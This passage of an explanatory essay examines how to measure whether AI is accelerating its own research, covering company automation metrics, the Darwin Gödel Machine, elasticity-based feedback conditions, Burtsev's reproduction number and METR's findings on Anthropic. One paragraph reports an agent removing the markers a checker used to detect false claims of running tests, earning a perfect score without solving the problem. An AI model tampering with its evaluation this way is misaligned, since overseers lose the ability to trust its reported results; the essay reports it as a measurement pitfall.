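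None of these metrics has a defined level that would be too high. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) observes that Anthropic has reported several such measures without proposing thresholds that would trigger limits on automation. The test for a doubling does have a threshold, but a company could automate much of its research before reaching it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* makes a related criticism, that Anthropic's argument overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before it could do all of it.

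### Is a better programmer a better improver?

People still take part in the research at all these companies, so the companies' figures mix AI's contribution with human work. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues presented in 2025, is a much smaller system in which a coding agent makes the improvements itself by editing its own program. Each new version attempts a set of programming tasks, and the system picks parents for the next versions from a growing archive of earlier ones. In one experiment, the best score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%.

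The language model inside the agent never changed. Only the program around it improved, for example by gaining better tools for viewing and editing files. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can make better use of a fixed model, but not that it can build a better one.

The score also measures how well an agent fixes bugs, whereas recursive self-improvement depends on how well it produces better agents. Zhang and colleagues argued that an agent that gets better at the first also gets better at the second, because editing an agent is itself a programming task. They tested this by running a second version of the system in which the original agent, rather than its descendants, made all the changes. That version ended with a lower score, which is evidence that the later agents were better at improving agents as well as at programming.

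But an agent that scores higher on tasks can still be worse at producing better agents. Suppose agent A scores 50% and agent B scores 45%, and each gets the same budget to produce ten successors. If A's successors average 51% and B's average 58%, B is the better improver, but a system that selected agents by their own scores would have chosen A. To measure whether agents are getting better at making improvements, we would have to give old and new agents the same starting program and resources, then compare what they build. The AI companies could run a similar test by giving successive models the same small model to improve, as long as they measured how good the resulting model was and not just how fast it trained.

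A system that can edit its own program may also be able to tamper with its score. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the Darwin Gödel Machine to stop its agents from falsely claiming to have run tests. A checking program used special markers in the agents' records to detect these claims. One version removed the markers, so the checker found nothing wrong and gave it a perfect score, although it hadn't solved the problem.

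A similar error can affect the companies' figures without any tampering. If a company replaces its AI rater with a newer model that gives higher ratings, the figures go up even when the work hasn't changed. Anthropic uses its own models to rate tasks for the R&D Automation Index, and a Claude model judges whether programming sessions succeed. By that measure, Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%. OpenAI also uses an AI classifier for its success rates.

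Suppose the old rater estimates that AI led 5% of the work in February, and a new one estimates that it led 25% in August. The company could have the old rater judge the August work too. If its estimate is 15%, half of the apparent rise came from changing the rater. Both raters could still share a bias, so people would also need to check a random sample of the tasks. For work with a measurable result, the company can rerun the final program itself, as METR did in the NanoGPT contest, and preferably use a machine that the agent can't access.

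## Can self-sustaining improvement be detected without a unit of intelligence?

Recursive self-improvement runs in a loop. Better algorithms make an AI model more capable, the model helps researchers, and the researchers find still better algorithms. Capability has no natural unit, but algorithmic efficiency does, because it is a ratio between two amounts of computation. A gain in efficiency leads, after one pass through the loop, to another gain in efficiency, and we can compare the two without measuring how much more capable the model became. Cunningham and colleagues used this idea in September 2026 to work out when AI progress would sustain its own acceleration.

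### Elasticity

An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a one-percent change in an input, with other inputs held fixed. If a bakery makes 0.7% more bread when it hires 1% more bakers, the elasticity of bread to bakers is 0.7. The elasticity is the same whether we count bread in loaves or tonnes. Elasticities also multiply along a chain. If 1% more bread leads to 0.5% more sandwiches, then 1% more bakers leads to 0.35% more sandwiches.

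Suppose first that a constant number of people do all the research. If the yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency doubles when efficiency doubles, the percentage growth rate stays the same and growth is exponential. If the improvement more than doubles, the growth rate rises. The growth rate therefore rises by itself only if the elasticity of yearly improvement with respect to existing efficiency is above 1. In traditional industries from farming to semiconductors, this elasticity has been well below 1, so steady growth has required more and more researchers.

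AI adds a second route from old improvements to new ones. Higher efficiency produces a more capable model, which adds to research effort, which produces more improvements. Suppose the direct elasticity is 0.5, so that growth would slow down without AI. The route through AI then has to supply more than the missing 0.5. If we divide what AI supplies by what is missing, we get the condition that Cunningham and colleagues use:

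return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

Each of the three factors is the percentage change in one quantity per 1% change in another. The return to research is how much faster efficiency grows in the long run when research effort grows 1% faster. Research effort combines human work with the computation used to run experiments and AI researchers. When growth is steady, the return is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.

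### Why the scale of capability cancels out

The condition still seems to need a ratio scale for capability, because "1% more capable" has no meaning on a scale with an arbitrary zero, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Cunningham and colleagues therefore define capability as *C* = *e*<sup>ECI</sup>, so each extra ECI point multiplies capability by about 2.72. On this scale, they estimate that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises capability by about 6.5%. At that rate, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points.

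We could just as well define capability as *e*<sup>ECI/10</sup>, so that a ten-point gain multiplies it by 2.72. Suppose each ECI point adds about 10% to research effort.

| | *C* = *e*<sup>ECI</sup> | *C* = *e*<sup>ECI/10</sup> |
|---|---|---|
| Response of capability to algorithmic efficiency | 6.5 | 0.65 |
| Response of research effort to capability | 0.1 | 1 |
| Product of the two | 0.65 | 0.65 |

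Rescaling divides one factor by ten and multiplies the other by ten. On either scale, making algorithms 2.72 times as efficient adds 6.5 ECI points and multiplies research effort by about 1.9.

The product also stays the same if a change of scale stretches some parts more than others, provided we measure both factors over the same range of models. That is hard in practice. Training computation for models since 2024 is uncertain, so the figure of 6.5 probably reflects older models better than new ones, but AI has only recently begun to help substantially with research. If we rescaled the ECI so that every point gained since February 2025 counted as two, the research effort added per point would halve for recent models. A response of 6.5 estimated from older models wouldn't change, so the product would halve as well. When the two factors come from different generations of models, we still have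 to assume that an ECI point is the same size throughout.

### Is the loop strong enough now?

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seemed to be tripling each year. With a capability response of 6.5, the remaining factor must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra ECI point must increase research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 raised its research productivity by 15%.

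Nobody has directly measured how much each point adds to research productivity, but a rough estimate is possible. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. If AI has since made research four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff survey suggested, each point has raised productivity by about 9% (1.09^16 ≈ 4). The product of the three factors is then about 0.56, a little over half of what self-sustaining acceleration requires.

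That conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithms are improving, and published estimates range from less than threefold a year to more than tenfold. If we replace threefold with tenfold and keep everything else the same, the return to research rises from 1 to 2.1. The threshold then falls to about 7% per point, and the same 9% now exceeds it.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Return to research | Threshold per ECI point | Product, if each point adds 9% |
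|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3× | 1.0 | 15% | 0.56 |
| 10× | 3× | 2.1 | 7% | 1.18 |
| 10× | 5× | 1.4 | 11% | 0.81 |
| 3× | 5× | 0.7 | 23% | 0.38 |

The second row isn't a better estimate than the first. Algorithms may be improving faster partly because companies are putting more effort into research, which would lower the return again, as in the third row. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months, so research effort may well be growing faster than threefold.

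The 9% is also uncertain and probably too high. Staff can exaggerate in surveys, and this survey was about Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8. It also measured how much more people produced, whereas research effort includes computation for experiments. If people's work and experiments matter equally, a fourfold rise in productivity only doubles research effort. Each ECI point then adds about 4%, and the product in the first row falls to 0.28.

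A second method uses budgets instead of surveys. If a company spends its money well, an input's share of the budget indicates its elasticity, because otherwise the company would do better by moving money between inputs. Cunningham and colleagues infer from older studies that, for research, a gain of one ECI point is equivalent to 15–30% more computation for running AI researchers. At the top of that range, a company would reach the 15% threshold only if it spent just over half its research budget on running AI. At the bottom, even spending the whole budget that way would fall slightly short. No company has published the share of its research budget that it spends on running AI.

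In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam thought the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, whereas a product of 0.56 would have to rise only 1.8-fold to reach 1. Whitfill and Cunningham call their calibration "very loose" and a first draft. The calibration is more useful for identifying what to measure than for deciding whether self-sustaining acceleration has begun.

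### Will it stay strong enough?

Elasticities change, so a loop that passes the test this year may fail it next year. Suppose training a model takes two processes that each use 50 units of computation, and AI can improve only one of them. A tenfold improvement cuts the total from 100 units to 55, which makes training 1.8 times as efficient. Another tenfold improvement cuts it to 50.5, an efficiency gain of only 9%. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt.

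Experiments could delay research in the same way. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) studies whether AI companies can replace experiments with more thinking. It compares the prices of computation and labour with how much of each OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek used, based on up to 11 years of data for each company.

Computation became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. From this, Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution between computation and research labor of 2.58. A value above 1 means that one input can readily replace the other, so at 2.58 a shortage of chips wouldn't stop a growing population of AI researchers from making progress. But frontier models had also grown, and useful experiments may have to grow with them. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-frontier-size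 experiments instead of FLOP, they found that an experiment had become more expensive relative to wages. The estimate fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and implies that extra research labor can't replace experiments at all.

So even without a unit of intelligence, the forecast can depend on a choice of unit, in this case the unit for research computation. The data can't show which unit is right, because there are only 27 yearly observations and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research computation was always a third of training computation. That assumption fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments in advance.

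Companies could learn more by giving randomly chosen teams extra staff or computation. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a cheaper option, asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computation, or both.

### What still depends on a scale

The condition determines whether algorithmic efficiency accelerates. Whether capability also accelerates depends on how we measure it. Suppose better algorithms raise a model's ECI from 150 by 6.5 points in one year, 6.63 in the next and 6.76 in the third. Capability defined as *e*<sup>ECI</sup> grows at a rising rate, but the ECI score itself grows by 4.3%, then 4.2%, then 4.1%. Those percentages depend on the ECI's arbitrary zero, and the choice of *e*<sup>ECI</sup> is also a convention.

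To allow for this, Cunningham and colleagues add a term for how much capability's response to efficiency changes as algorithms improve. They think the term is close to zero, because the ECI has risen in nearly a straight line with the logarithm of training computation. On a scale with a ceiling, such as the percentage of correct answers, the response would have to shrink as scores approached 100%.

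They also distinguish narrow capability, which helps find better algorithms, from broad capability, which affects the wider economy. Only narrow capability feeds back into the loop. AI might therefore keep getting better at speeding up training code, and perhaps at mathematics and games, where answers are easy to check, while improving slowly at running a hospital. A breakthrough in narrow work could also improve broad capability, for example if it led to a method for learning from very few examples. Judging whether broad capability is accelerating requires choosing which tasks count and how to weight them.

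The return to research and capability's response must use the same measure of algorithmic efficiency. If they do, squaring every efficiency figure would double the first, halve the second and leave their product unchanged. The calibration takes its 6.5 from the effect of extra training computation and assumes that better algorithms have the same effect. That assumption can fail when an algorithm's benefit grows with scale, as it did when Transformers replaced LSTMs.

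### Burtsev's reproduction number

The mathematician's version of the test in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, by Mikhail Burtsev, resembles the reproduction number of an epidemic, which is how many people each patient infects. It also resembles the *k* of Yudkowsky's reactor. Burtsev's formula is

*R* = χ*a*/σ

Here *a* is how much a gain in capability could raise research productivity, χ (chi) is the fraction of that benefit that reaches the next model after review, testing and training, and σ (sigma) is how much harder further progress becomes as capability rises. A small extra gain leads to larger ones in later generations if *R* is above 1, but its effect fades if *R* is below 1.

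Suppose a small gain in capability could make research 3% more productive, but only half of that benefit gets through, and the same gain makes further progress 2% harder. Then *R* is 1.5/2 = 0.75. If the company improves its review process so that 80% gets through, *R* rises to 2.4/2 = 1.2. The loop has crossed the threshold with the same model, so no particular level of intelligence marks the crossing.

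Doubling the size of the unit of capability doubles both *a* and σ, so *R* stays the same. However, switching from a logarithmic scale to an ordinary one can move *R* across the threshold. Suppose the small gain in the example is a rise of 0.01 in the logarithm of the number of tasks a system completes per dollar, which is 1% more tasks. With *R* at 0.75, progress on the logarithmic scale slows by 0.5%, the difference between 2% and 1.5%. On the ordinary scale, that slower percentage growth applies to a number that is 1% higher, so progress speeds up by about 0.5%. Further progress becomes only 1% harder on that scale, and *R* is 1.5.

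Both calculations describe the same system, so *R* has a definite meaning only after someone fixes the shape of the scale. Cunningham and colleagues fix it by asking whether the percentage growth of algorithmic efficiency rises. Burtsev bases his scale on cost.

### Measuring capability by cost

Burtsev takes a fixed set of research tasks and a fixed standard of quality. For each task, he compares the lowest cost of completing it at the start with the lowest cost now, using the same prices for chips and labour so that cheaper chips alone don't count as progress. The gain in capability is the weighted average of the logarithms of these falls in cost:

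capability gain = sum of weight × ln(cost at the start / cost now)

Suppose the cost of writing code falls tenfold, the cost of analysing results falls by half, and the cost of choosing experiments doesn't change. The natural logarithms of 10, 2 and 1 are 2.30, 0.69 and 0. Now suppose every cost falls to a third of its previous level in the next generation. That adds 1.10 whatever the weights are.

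| Weights for coding, analysis and choosing experiments | Gain in the first generation | Equivalent fall in cost | Gain in the second generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 1.00 | 2.7× | 1.10 |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 1.91 | 6.8× | 1.10 |
| 10%, 10%, 80% | 0.30 | 1.3× | 1.10 |

If the generations take equally long, the rate of progress rises slightly with equal weights, falls by more than 40% if coding gets most of the weight, and more than triples if choosing experiments does. The costs are the same in every row.

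Weighting tasks by their budget shares can exaggerate the benefit when research needs every task. If each of the three tasks originally cost $100, a project that needs all of them falls in price from $300 to $160. This 1.9-fold saving is smaller than the 2.7-fold saving in the first row.

The scale also works only for tasks that the old version could already do, since any other task has no starting cost to compare. This is one reason it can't be a universal measure of intelligence, and Burtsev presents it only as a local measure of research capability. For measuring cost reductions on familiar work, though, it has a clear advantage over a benchmark score, because anyone who accepts the tasks and weights can check the result in dollars.

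### Why fast progress isn't enough

A company can make rapid progress simply by spending more. In Burtsev's model, ten times the baseline research productivity makes improvements arrive ten times as fast, but it also makes the easy ones run out ten times as fast, so *R* doesn't change. In one of his scenarios, *R* stays below 1, yet feedback from AI still brings artificial superintelligence about 22 years earlier than it would otherwise come. The inputs to these scenarios are assumptions, because nobody has estimated *a*, χ or σ separately.

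Even a lasting increase in the pace of progress caused by AI can come from a loop that can't sustain itself. Suppose new staff and chips would improve algorithms by 10% over some period, and the product of the three elasticities is 0.5. To a first approximation, that 10% leads to a further 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, for a total of 20%, so AI has doubled the pace of progress. But if the company stopped adding staff and chips, each round of improvement would be smaller than the last. In general, if the product *p* is below 1, the loop multiplies a steady pace by 1/(1 − *p*). A loop with a product of 0.9 would therefore make progress ten times as fast but still not sustain itself.

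This matters for METR's November 2026 findings about Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included.

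METR was confident that faster growth in training computation hadn't caused the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't account for how long it had lasted. Most of the supporting evidence isn't public. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also thought that the index might exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the earlier period might have been unusually slow.

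Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that training computation also contributes to capability. If AI did double overall progress, algorithms would therefore have to be improving about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. By the formula for a steady pace, that speedup requires a loop strength of only 0.6 to 0.67. However, the acceleration was only about a year old, so the pace may not have settled. Cotra argues that faster research uses up easy ideas faster, so AI's help must keep growing just to maintain the new pace. She estimates that AI must now be making researchers about ten times as productive.

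In informal polls, Anthropic staff using its best internal model put the figure at about 12 times, double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If research effort doubled between those two models, the loop would pass the 15% threshold as long as the newer model was less than 4.5 ECI points better. If experiments matter as much as labour, research effort rose by only about 40%, and the newer model's lead would have to be less than about 2.3 points. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, so we can't use them to determine which side of the threshold Anthropic is on.

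A loop can also be above the threshold while progress still looks ordinary. Each gain takes time to produce a better model, and Burtsev's scenarios assume a delay of half a year. With *R* at 1.2 and that delay, the effect of a small extra gain can't double in less than about 1.9 years, however much the company spends on research. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) similarly finds that capability can approach infinity on a finite date only if the time needed to go around the loop shrinks rapidly towards zero.

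Measurements at a single company could miss the threshold too, because companies learn from one another. Suppose three companies each have an *R* of 0.6 from their own work, and each also gains 0.25 from each of the other two. None could sustain amplification alone, but together they have an *R* of 1.1.

An experiment on the improvement loop itself would give the most direct evidence. A company could randomly assign research teams either its newest model or the previous one, give each team the same amount of computation for experiments, and measure how much each improved training efficiency. Repeating this with each new model would show whether AI's contribution was growing faster than the work was getting harder. The company would have to count computation and choose what the trained models should be able to do, but it wouldn't have to measure their intelligence.
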